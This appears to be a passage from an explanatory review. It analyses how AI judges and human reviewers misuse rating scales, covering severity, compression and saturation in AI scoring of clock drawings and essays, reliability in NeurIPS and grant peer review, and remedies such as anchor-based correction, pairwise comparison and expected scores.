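| The same, without clinical wording or examples | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

Examples helped a lot at the top of the scale but only a little at the bottom. Removing the clinical wording made the scores worse overall. Since neither change eliminated the pattern, Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models inherently avoid extreme scores. They suggest that the models may have learned this from human raters during training on human preferences, though they did not test this.

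Part of the pattern is unavoidable, because a wrong score for a 0 has to be too high and a wrong score for a 5 has to be too low. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 made errors towards the centre on 34.0% of all drawings and the transformer on 25.6%. But about 70% of GPT-5's errors towards the centre were on zeros and fives.

Noise alone does not explain the result, however, because GPT-5 is biased at both ends of the scale relative to the human scores. It got 65% of the zeros and 78% of the fives wrong. If its estimates were unbiased and scattered symmetrically, and it rounded them to the nearest whole score, it would get at most half of each wrong.

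The compression is modest. Zhang and colleagues plotted each model's average score at each human score level and compared the slopes, which correspond to w. GPT-5's slope was 0.049 lower than the transformer's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.096. This makes the gap between GPT-5's average scores for zeros and fives about a quarter of a point smaller than the transformer's.

The results at the top of the scale do not look like compression. GPT-5 gave the top score to 26 drawings worth 4 but to only 22 worth 5. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can give top scores but holds them back. Compression alone cannot explain the reversal, however, because a judge that merely held back top scores would still give them to the drawings it rated best, and more of those should be worth 5.

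The difference between 26 and 22 is small enough to be chance, but GPT-5's other scores were no better at separating the two levels. It gave a 4 or 5 to 82 of the 100 fives and, based on its overall accuracy on good drawings, to about 80 of the 100 fours. If we took one four and one five at random and guessed that the one GPT-5 scored higher was the five, choosing at random when the scores were tied or both 3 or below, we would be right about 49% of the time. GPT-5 could recognise good clocks, but it could not tell which of them the human scorers considered best.

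At the bottom of the scale, GPT-5 preserved the order to some extent. It gave a 0 to 34 of the drawings worth 0 and to only two of those worth 1, so its scores of 0 were informative but too rare. One possible reason is that the prompt, including the version without clinical wording, described the drawing as a clock, which may have made more of the scribbles recognisable as one.

The prompt experiments also count against a general tendency to avoid extremes, which should weaken or strengthen at both ends together. Removing the clinical wording cut the share of correct fives from 22% to 5% but left the zeros almost unchanged. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 lacked information about where the human scorers drew the line between an accurate clock and a reasonably accurate one. The transformer could learn that line from roughly 50,000 drawings set aside for developing the classifiers, and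 GPT-5 did better once it had seen 30. The human scores also contain errors, so some drawings labelled 5 may have deserved a 4.

How much these errors matter depends on how the scores are used. Zhang and colleagues count any score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment, so scoring a 0 as 1 or a 5 as 4 never changes the screening result, although they stress the danger to screening. The other three judges made more serious mistakes, giving 3 or less to between 55% and 72% of the drawings worth 4 or 5. They hardly ever scored an impaired patient's drawing above 3, so their screening errors were mainly good drawings marked as impaired.

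### What happens with essays

Researchers have tested AI judges much more widely on essays, and the most consistent finding is that they grade harshly. Their scores are pulled towards the middle of the scale in some collections of essays but not in others.

The clearest report of scores clustering in the middle comes from a small study, *MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), in which language models scored 48 practice essays for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. When scoring separate qualities, such as organisation and grammar, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, stayed near the middle, while the human scores covered the full range. The models also showed some grade inflation. However, the essays were published samples with commentaries, and publishers presumably choose samples to illustrate every level, which would explain why the human scores covered the full range.

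Kucia and colleagues used far more essays, and their five open models mostly scored too low. The best of them, Llama 3.1 70B, also spread its scores less widely than the human raters did. On a six-point scale for whole essays, the human scores had a standard deviation of 1.01. Llama's was 0.72 when the prompt gave only the ends of the scale and 0.91 when it included the full rubric. The rubric also reduced the average bias from −0.39 to −0.05. Much of the narrow spread, and almost all of the severity, therefore came from leaving the meaning of the scores out of the prompt.

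The same remedy failed on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners. With either prompt, Llama scored grammar about one point too low on a five-point scale, and the full rubric made its scores bunch together even more. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters make allowances for learners, while a model given no information about the writers may judge them by native-speaker standards.

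Newer models make similar errors on these essays. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested fast versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 on seven sets of work with graded scales. All three gave lower scores than the human raters on six of the sets. On ELLIPSE, 36.3% of the human labels were 4 or 5, but no judge gave those scores more than 4.2% of the time. The judges may tend to avoid high marks, or their instructions may have left out rating conventions that the human raters knew. Rao and Callison-Burch say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

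The apparent bias in their study also depended on how the reference scores were rounded. The ELLIPSE labels are averages of several raters' marks, and nearly half fall exactly between two levels. Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these up. Against the rounded labels, Decider, a classifier that returns a probability for each level, scored 0.46 levels too low. It was 0.23 too low against the unrounded averages and had almost no bias when the halfway averages were rounded down.

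*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most useful of these studies for separating severity from compression. Twelve models, including versions of Claude, Llama and Amazon's Nova, scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. The models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation doesn't change when a judge takes the same number of points off every essay, so it doesn't measure severity.

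These judges may also have pulled scores strongly towards the middle. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. But each essay had only one human score, and noise in those scores can produce this pattern even when a judge has no bias.

Sunkavalli therefore turned to an American collection of essays, each scored independently by two trained raters. He grouped the essays by the first rater's score and measured the judges' errors against the second rater's. The first rater's random errors affect how the essays are grouped but not the second rater's scores, so they no longer create false compression. If anything, the method understates real compression, because the groups differ less in true quality than in the first rater's scores.

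The results differed across the collection's four sets of essays. In two sets, all 11 of the judges still available compressed their scores. In one of these, the median slope of the error was −0.72 points on a scale spanning 5 points. A third set showed no compression. In the fourth, a set of long narratives, the pattern was reversed, and the judges' scores rose relative to the second rater's as the essays improved. Severity was much more consistent, as every judge scored below the human average on all four sets.

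In Sunkavalli's results, the same models pulled scores towards the middle on some essays and did the opposite on others. A general aversion to extreme scores does not easily explain this. The pattern fits better with judges that put the boundaries between marks in the wrong places, in ways that depend on the rubric and the kind of essay. Some judges also give too many answers scores near the top of the scale.

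### Correcting bias and reducing noise

If a judge's errors are predictable, its users can measure them on a sample of essays that people have scored, called anchor essays, and adjust the remaining scores. The simplest correction adds the same number of points to every score, which removes severity but leaves compression unchanged.

To undo compression, the user also has to stretch the scores. With w = 0.8 and m = 3, subtracting 0.6 and dividing by 0.8 turns 4.6 back into 5 and 1.4 back into 1, but makes the noise 25% larger. If the user instead fits the best prediction of the human score from the judge's score, the results will usually be compressed again, for the same reason that an uncertain grader hedges.

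Sunkavalli tested three corrections on the Brazilian essays, using 100 anchor essays and measuring the error on others. The figures are root-mean-square errors in points out of 1,000, averaged over the judges.

| Correction | What it does | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the scores as they are | 191 |
| Mean offset | Shifts every score by the same amount | 160 |
| Linear equating | Shifts and stretches the scores to match the human mean and spread | 154 |
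| Equipercentile mapping | Replaces each score with the human score at the same percentile | 178 |

Most of the gain came from the shift, and ten anchor essays were enough to bring the error down to 167. Stretching added little beyond the shift, and the difference was within the uncertainty. Equipercentile mapping can in principle correct a bias of any shape, but it has to estimate the whole curve, and it fitted noise in the 100 anchors.

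These corrections can greatly affect who passes. If the human scores are taken as correct, Nova Lite, one of the most severe judges, would have wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600. After a shift based on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

A small sample can be enough to detect an average bias but not compression. Kucia and colleagues found that five or ten essays were typically enough to show that a model was too harsh or too lenient overall. Detecting compression requires enough excellent and poor anchors to show how the bias changes along the scale, and excellent work may be rare.

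A correction also stops being valid when the judge changes. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by an average of 133 points, so students at a school that switched versions would have appeared to get much worse. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would usually detect four of the five version changes in the study. The fifth shifted scores by only 19 points and needed about 100 essays to detect.

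Changing the prompt can have similar effects. Examples improved GPT-5's clock scores, but Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed that adding one example of a 4-point answer shifted a judge's scores for unrelated answers. Across the five models they tested, adding a reference answer marked as a 5 changed between 35% and 49% of the scores. Anyone who adds examples therefore needs to measure the bias again.

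Averaging repeated calls to the same judge removes the noise between runs but not the judge's severity or compression. The average of many runs approaches wq + (1 − w)m, plus whatever that judge always gets wrong about the particular essay. In Sunkavalli's data, noise between runs made up only 7.8% of the total variance in scores, compared with 16.7% for differences in severity between judges and 14.3% for their lasting disagreements about particular essays. One or two calls were enough to give reproducible scores. Much of the variation between calls came from the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's output, and lowering it to zero moved the judges' average scores by no more than nine points.

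Combining judges could cancel their mistakes about particular essays, but only if the judges make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that their judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of graded work. The median verdict of several judges was never clearly better than that of the most accurate single judge.

Correcting the scale cannot fix errors in ordering. If a user treated a 4 from GPT-5 as a 4.5, the average scores for clock drawings would be more accurate. But drawings worth 4 and drawings worth 5 would still get the same mixture of scores, so the user still couldn't tell them apart.

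## Telling excellent work from good work in peer review

Scientific referees, like GPT-5 with the clock drawings, may recognise good papers without being able to tell which are the best. Unlike judges in most sports, who agree closely about the best performances, referees have no list of faults to deduct. They must judge how original and important the research is, usually before anyone has used it. The best-known evidence on how well they do this comes from two experiments at a conference.

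### The NeurIPS experiments

NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. Both committees reached a decision on 166 papers. They agreed to accept 22 and reject 101, and disagreed about the other 43. One committee accepted 44 papers and the other 43, so each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

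The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with more papers. The conference was by then receiving more than five times as many submissions, and many researchers believed that reviewing had become more erratic. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, found no sign that it had.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
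|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Rejected by both, or withdrawn | 101 | 580 |
| Split | 43 | 203 |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Share of rejections that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

Many of the splits were close calls. In 2021 the chairs took the papers on which the two committees had disagreed, showed members the other committee's reviews, and received comments on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the member called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the member stood by the original decision, and in only 7% the member thought the other committee was right. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

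The committees agreed even less about the very best papers. The conference gives a few accepted papers a talk or a "spotlight". One committee recommended 29 of the 882 papers for these, and the other recommended 25. Only three papers were on both lists. On average, 89% of each committee's top choices were missing from the other's list, compared with the 97% expected if both had chosen at random.

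### Scores and citations

Cortes and Lawrence (2021) reanalyzed the 2014 scores from the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They estimated that about half of the variation in scores was subjective, meaning that it came from individual reviewers' opinions rather than from a judgment the paper's reviewers shared. The correlation between a paper's score and its number of citations was 0.05 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the review process identified poor papers well but was bad at identifying good ones.

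Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since they also depend on fashion and on how many people work on a topic. Lawrence thinks the conference judges technical skill well and impact badly. If he is right, the scores could accurately reflect technical skill, which citations do not measure.

Acceptance may also bring a paper citations by making it more visible. Cortes and Lawrence therefore analysed accepted and rejected papers separately, but this does not remove the problem entirely. Of the 1,264 rejected papers, they traced 680, and 427 of those had been published elsewhere. If higher-scoring papers were more likely to get into good venues, and publication there brought citations, some of the 0.22 correlation for rejected papers comes from later publication. Added visibility can't explain the low correlation for accepted papers, because talks and spotlights presumably went mostly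 to papers with high scores, and the extra attention should have raised the correlation.

A more serious difficulty is that selection narrows the range of scores. Height is useful for predicting who will be good at basketball, but much less so among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Statisticians call this range restriction. Let r be the correlation between scores and citations among all papers, and let u be the standard deviation of the scores in a selected group divided by their standard deviation among all papers. The scores account for a share r² of the variation in citations, and other things account for the remaining 1 − r². Selecting papers by score multiplies the first part by u² and leaves the second unchanged, so the correlation within the group is

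r′ = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.5 and u = 0.4, the correlation drops to about 0.22, even though the reviewers are as accurate within the group as outside it.

Range restriction lowers the correlation more among accepted papers than among rejected ones, because a selective conference accepts a narrow band of scores. If scores follow a normal curve and the conference accepts the top quarter, u, the ratio of a group's standard deviation to that of all papers, is 0.49 for accepted papers and 0.73 for rejected ones. The 2014 correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers then implies a correlation of 0.29 among all papers and 0.15 among accepted ones. So if reviewers were equally accurate on both groups, the correlation among accepted papers would be about two thirds of that among rejected papers.

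The actual figure of 0.05 is lower still, but with 414 accepted papers, chance would typically move a correlation by about 0.05, and the figure for rejected papers is uncertain too. The gap between 0.15 and 0.05 falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. The calculation is also rough, because the committees did not select strictly by score and nearly half of the rejected papers were never traced. Comparing slopes would be fairer than comparing correlations, since selecting papers by score doesn't change how many extra citations go with an extra point.

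*Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2024) updated the citation counts to May 2024 and again found very little correlation between scores and citations among accepted papers, and a slight trend among rejected ones. This makes it less likely that the best papers had just needed more time to gain recognition. But the update uses the same papers and scores, so it is not an independent test, and range restriction affects it just as much. Among accepted papers, citations correlated weakly with reviewers' ratings of likely impact (1 or 2) and somewhat more strongly with reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Lawrence suggests that clear or elegant papers may both make reviewers confident and attract citations.

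### Agreement about acceptance and rejection

The committees' decisions bear more directly on Cortes and Lawrence's conclusion, but they support it less than they seem to. In 2014 each committee confirmed 82% of the other's rejections but only 51% of its acceptances. Most of this difference arises because acceptances are rare. Two committees that each picked a quarter of the papers at random would agree with 75% of each other's rejections and 25% of each other's acceptances.

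To correct for this, we can subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the most that the committees could have gained over chance. Suppose that both committees accept a share a of the papers, and that they split on a share d. They agree on 1 − d/(2a) of the acceptances, where chance would give a. They agree on 1 − d/(2(1 − a)) of the rejections, where chance would give 1 − a. After the correction, both figures come to

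1 − d/(2a(1 − a)).

This is 0.33 for the 2014 experiment and 0.35 for 2021. The two corrected figures are equal whenever the committees accept the same number of papers, so a table of yes-or-no decisions can't show whether referees recognise bad work better than good work.

Psychologists had the same argument in the early 1990s. Cicchetti (1991), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, compared pairs of reviews of papers submitted to journals. The reviewers agreed on 70% to 78% of rejections but on only 44% to 66% of acceptances. Two commentators, Demorest and Wasserman, reanalysed the data and found that the difference disappeared when they corrected for chance. Cicchetti conceded the point and explained that this always happens in tables with two categories when the two sets of reviews have the same totals.

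Cicchetti thought that referees in some specialised fields might agree more about what to accept than about what to reject. The same arithmetic could explain this apparent exception where journals accept most of the papers they receive, even if the referees are no better at recognising good work.

With more than two categories, the corrected figures can differ from one category to another. For the journal *American Psychologist*, Cicchetti required agreement of at least 70% before the correction and 0.40 after it. Only "reject" met both conditions, with 75.9% and 0.52. This is some evidence that referees really agree more about bad papers, but the 70% condition still favours common verdicts over rare ones.

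The two NeurIPS committees in 2021 disagreed about as much as we would expect if reviewers were equally accurate at every level of quality. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.59. Suppose that these averages follow normal curves, with the same noise for all papers, and that each committee accepts the 23% of papers with the highest scores. Each would then reject 49% of the other's choices, compared with the actual 51%. If each accepted only the top 3%, it would reject about three quarters of the other's choices. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions, and in this model that happens even though reviewers are no worse at judging excellent papers.

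The model predicts that about seven papers would be on both lists for talks and spotlights, but only three were. That shortfall could easily be chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues also point out that the choice of talks depends on things other than the scores, such as whether a paper will interest a broad audience.

### Funding decisions

Grant agencies have the same problem as selective conferences, because they can often fund only a small share of applications. Pier and colleagues (2018) asked experts to review 25 applications that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had already funded. They found no agreement among the reviewers, with an estimated reliability (the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences) of zero and a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Hamilton (2018), in a University of Wisconsin–Madison news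 article, described the result as showing that reviewers can't tell great proposals from good ones.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, objected that this result says little about grant review in general. The 25 applications came from roughly the top 18%, so they differed much less in quality than applications usually do. For example, if a single review has a reliability of 0.3 across all applications, and selection removes half of the variance in quality but leaves the noise unchanged, the reliability among the selected applications is 0.18. With few applications and few reviews of each, the estimated reliability can also be exactly zero when the true value is higher.

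Erosheva and colleagues checked this with two sets of real reviews that covered the whole range of quality, one of 2,076 NIH applications and the other of 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Reliability was above 0.6 in both sets. When they kept only the best or only the worst applications, reliability estimates of zero became plausible, but zeros were more likely among the best in both sets. This supports Cortes and Lawrence's conclusion better than the NeurIPS decisions do, because it compares the two ends directly. It does not show why the best applications are harder to separate. They may differ less in quality, or their scores may be closer together because the scale leaves no room above them.

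Range restriction does not make reviewers' scores more useful, however, to a funder who can afford only some of the best applications. If the good applications are nearly equal, the choice among them matters less, but the scores are still a poor guide to which is best.

### When reviewers agree more about the best work

Whether reviewers agree more at the top or the bottom can depend on how researchers measure agreement. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* used a scale from 1 (best) to 5 and counted scores below 2.0 as fundable. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Yet their scores were further apart for the poorer applications. Reviewers who give an application 1.8 and 2.1 disagree about funding it, even though their scores are closer than a 3 and a 4, which both mean no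 funding.

The percentages also depend on how rare good scores are. If two reviewers each considered 22% of applications fundable and their chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.15, they would agree on 34% of the fundable ones and 81% of the others. In this study, pairs of more expert reviewers disagreed about fundability as often as less expert pairs, and their scores were slightly further apart.

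Other studies that looked at the scores themselves found good agreement about strong applications. Cicchetti cites a 1977 study of American Heart Association grants in which reviewers' scores varied least for the applications with the best grades and most for those with the worst. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU’s Seventh Framework*, found very high agreement about applications for European research fellowships and related grants, and suggested that this may be partly because the applications were generally strong. Both results fit the pattern in most sports, but neither shows that reviewers can rank the best applications correctly.

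Reviewers can give similar scores without reliably distinguishing between applications. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of Norwegian grant applications from four funders that all use a scale from 1 to 7. At the Foundation Dam, reviewers agreed most closely, with scores differing from the application's average by only 0.54 points. But the reliability of a single review there was 0.18, the lowest of the four. Dam's scores had the narrowest spread, so even small disagreements were large compared with the differences between applications.

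In a wine competition, the same judge can taste the same wine more than once without knowing it. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition*, reports trials in which judges received 30 wines at a time, including three glasses from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored all three within a single medal category. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, so the difficulty with good work need not come from differences in taste between judges. The medal categories may again explain part of this difference in consistency, because a judge who gives no medal to any wine below a certain standard gives a poor wine and a terrible one the same result.

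### Adding more reviewers

Hesselberg and colleagues found that adjusting scores for each reviewer's harshness or leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications, which no general adjustment can remove.

Averaging over more reviewers does help, because their individual reactions partly cancel. If a single review has reliability ρ, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

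kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application, about two to three times as many as they had, to reach a reliability of 0.75, which is commonly considered good. Separating the best applications from one another would take more reviewers. If the reliability of a single review among those applications is only 0.1, reaching 0.75 would take 27.

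## How AI judges crowd answers at the top of the scale

AI judges often give most competent answers the same high score, a problem called saturation. Anyone who wants the best answer then has to choose among the tied ones at random, whereas a conference can at least rank its papers by their average scores, even if the ranking is unreliable. Unlike compression, saturation erases the order of the answers, so stretching the scale can't correct it.

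*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives the example of four answers to one prompt, worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge would pick the first. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected value is their average, about 0.74. The loss of 0.16 comes from failing to separate one excellent answer from three good ones. A judge that ranked the first answer highest would lose nothing, even if it misordered the other three.

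### GPT-5 and 5,000 prompts

Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, to measure how much this matters. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models: two from the same 70-billion-parameter model, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger version. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. The data included reference scores from 0 to 1, which Landesberg acknowledges are only a proxy for quality.

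For each prompt, Landesberg took the answer with the highest GPT-5 score, breaking ties at random, and calculated what he calls recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks),

where each quality is an average over all prompts. Recovery is 0% for a judge no better than chance and 100% for a perfect one. GPT-5 achieved 21%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

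When GPT-5 gave two answers different scores, its order matched the reference scores 68% of the time, excluding pairs with equal reference scores. But it gave equal scores to about 67% of pairs, compared with 16% in the reference scores, and for 99% of prompts at least two answers tied for the highest score.

The ties arise more because GPT-5 gives answers to the same prompt the same one or two scores than because it used only about 20 different scores overall, which Landesberg largely blames. Twenty levels would be plenty if the judge spread its answers over them. If each answer were equally likely to land on any of the 20, only 5% of pairs would tie, and about 10% of sets of four would have a tie for first place. In Landesberg's own calculations for a fixed amount of noise, a judge with 20 levels recovers 54.9% of the possible gain, compared with 57.6% for one with unlimited levels.

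### Why the overall correlation looks better

GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, a level many developers would consider acceptable. Some of that correlation comes from questions that every model answers poorly, because those answers all have low GPT-5 scores and low reference scores. This agreement doesn't help anyone choose between answers to the same question.

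To remove it, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores and correlated what was left. This within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so the overall correlation splits into two parts:

0.47 = r_b √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_w √(0.26 × 0.19).

Here r_b is the correlation between the prompts' average scores on the two measures, and r_w is the within-prompt correlation. With r_w = 0.27, the second part is 0.06, and the other 0.41 comes from differences between prompts. If we replaced every GPT-5 score with GPT-5's average for that prompt, all four answers to each prompt would tie and recovery would be zero, but the overall correlation would rise slightly to 0.48.

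Including obviously bad answers also inflates the figures. The data included a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Adding it raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the other four. A benchmark that mixes good answers with terrible ones is therefore a poor measure of a judge's accuracy at the top of the scale.

Pooling different tasks can have a similar effect. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues compared the average scores of six AI judges with those of 12 people on six kinds of task. When both groups graded from 0 to 5, their agreement was 0.85 with all the tasks pooled, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.91 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but 0.58 for summaries and 0.52 for answers to open-ended questions.

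The within-prompt correlation, r_w, is a much better guide to how well a judge will choose. If quality and scores both follow normal curves, with no ties, and we measure each in standard deviations from the prompt's average, then answers with score s have an average quality of r_w × s. The highest of four scores is, on average, as far above the mean as the highest of four qualities, so recovery, the fraction of the possible gain that the judge's pick achieves, equals r_w. Landesberg's results for five other judges, on a sample of 500 prompts, come close to this.

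| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

GPT-5 reached 21%, below the predicted 27%. Landesberg attributes the gap to ties and to departures from the normal curve. The full effect of the ties is probably larger, because they also lower the within-prompt correlation.

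Choosing the best answer may be even harder when all the candidates come from one model with the same instructions, as they often do in practice. In a pilot with such candidates, GPT-4.1-mini's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with those of the reference judge, GPT-5.2, but it recovered only 2% of the possible gain. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable.

### High scores for good and bad answers

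Other judges bunch their scores in the same way. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 12 judges 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. On a scale from 1 to 10, the preferred answers nearly always got high scores, often above 8, but some judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest most answers seem strong when a judge sees them on their own.

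Their figures also show that a longer scale helps little. Averaged over the 12 judges, the two answers tied 53% of the time on a five-point scale and 36% of the time on a ten-point scale. But if we break ties at random, the judges agreed with GPT-4's preferences 60.4% of the time on the five-point scale and 61.0% on the ten-point scale, which suggests that they were mostly guessing when the longer scale separated answers that had tied on the shorter one.

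In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score its own answers to 500 difficult prompts on 13 different numerical scales. Converted to a range of 0 to 100, its average score was between 88 and 98 on every scale. Some of these high scores may have been deserved, but the comparison includes no human scores to check them against. Judges may also favour their own answers.

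AI judges can also score poor answers too generously. In Tiwari (2026), *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small judges scored 300 answers from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. Nine people scored the same answers and agreed closely with one another. Llama 3 8B's scores averaged 23 points out of 100 above the human ratings, and Qwen2.5 7B's averaged 9.5 points above. Both judges were still consistent, with Llama giving the same score in all three runs for 97% of the answers and Qwen for 92%.

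Judges can also use the same scale very differently. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. All four were told to reserve 10 for completely correct and rigorous solutions, and five of the nine AI-written solutions to each problem were wrong. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS used much of the scale, while two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, especially the larger one, gave scores close to 10 most of the time.

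### Asking which answer is better

If a judge gives two answers the same score, we can show it both and ask which is better. Landesberg did this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% with separate scoring to 3.9% with direct comparison, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. GPT-5 could tell apart many of the answers it had scored the same. In 3,662 pairs, its separate scores had tied although the reference scores differed. When it compared these answers directly, it chose a winner in 98% of the pairs and was right 78.5% of the time.

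Accuracy was 66% for the smallest gaps in quality between answers and 94% for the largest. This limits the harm from errors, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal answers loses little quality, but it also means that comparisons help least when the best answer is only slightly better than the next.

The jump in recovery overstates what users can expect. It comes from choosing between two answers, which is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately bad answer. Landesberg also compared four answers in pairs and counted how many of the others each one beat. Recovery rose from 21% to 51%, but hardly any prompts had comparisons for all six possible pairs.

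When Landesberg ran every comparison, the result reversed, and scoring answers separately worked better than comparing them. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26% of the possible gain by scoring separately and 12% by comparing. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 80% and 69%. Comparing every pair also used more than twice as much text. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 80% is so far above its 21% in the main study that the two tests can't be directly comparable. The results are still a reason to test pairwise judging on the actual task before relying on it. Landesberg also cites research in which side-by-side comparison amplified judges' biases.

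### Finer scores from the judge's probabilities

Another remedy is to use the probability of each possible score instead of keeping only the most likely one, as most users do. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every possible next token, so we can read off the probability of each number when the model is about to write a score.

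Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and gives another a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. The most likely score for both is 8, so they tie on that measure, but their expected scores (the averages weighted by probability) are 8.4 and 7.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that the most likely score can discard differences that the expected score preserves.

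Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested the idea with four judges in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* and found the expected score more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9, using the expected score raised GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 84.0% to 88.0% on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs. The accuracy of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

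Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and the expected scores picked the right answer in 72% of those. Guessing would have got half of them right, so breaking ties added 0.17 × 0.22, or 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. Offering more numbers was a less reliable way to avoid ties, since GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often on a 99-point scale than on the nine-point one.

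The method helps less when the judge explains its reasoning before giving a score. The explanation usually determines the score, so the probabilities are more concentrated on one number. With reasoning, using the expected score improved GPT-4o's accuracy by only 2.3 points. Models that always reason before answering may therefore gain less from the method.

Girrbach and colleagues tested expected scores on ten sets of answer pairs. They also had the judges rank answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the rankings with GPT-5-mini's.

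| Judge | Pairs correct, whole scores | Pairs correct, expected scores | Ranking correlation, whole scores | Ranking correlation, expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.40 | −0.15 |

The probabilities can be misleading, as they were for Qwen3 14B. For this model, Girrbach and colleagues got better results from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict quality from the judge's internal activations. The probe got 78% of the pairs right and had a ranking correlation of 0.46. The researchers also got 78% of the pairs right by asking the judge whether the answer was good and using the probability of "yes", but with most judges nearly all of those probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

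Users who can't see a model's probabilities can approximate the expected score by running the judge several times and averaging the scores. In Landesberg's test on 500 prompts, averaging five runs cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but the share of correct picks rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Averaging also helps only if scores vary between runs, and the scores from Tiwari's judges hardly varied.

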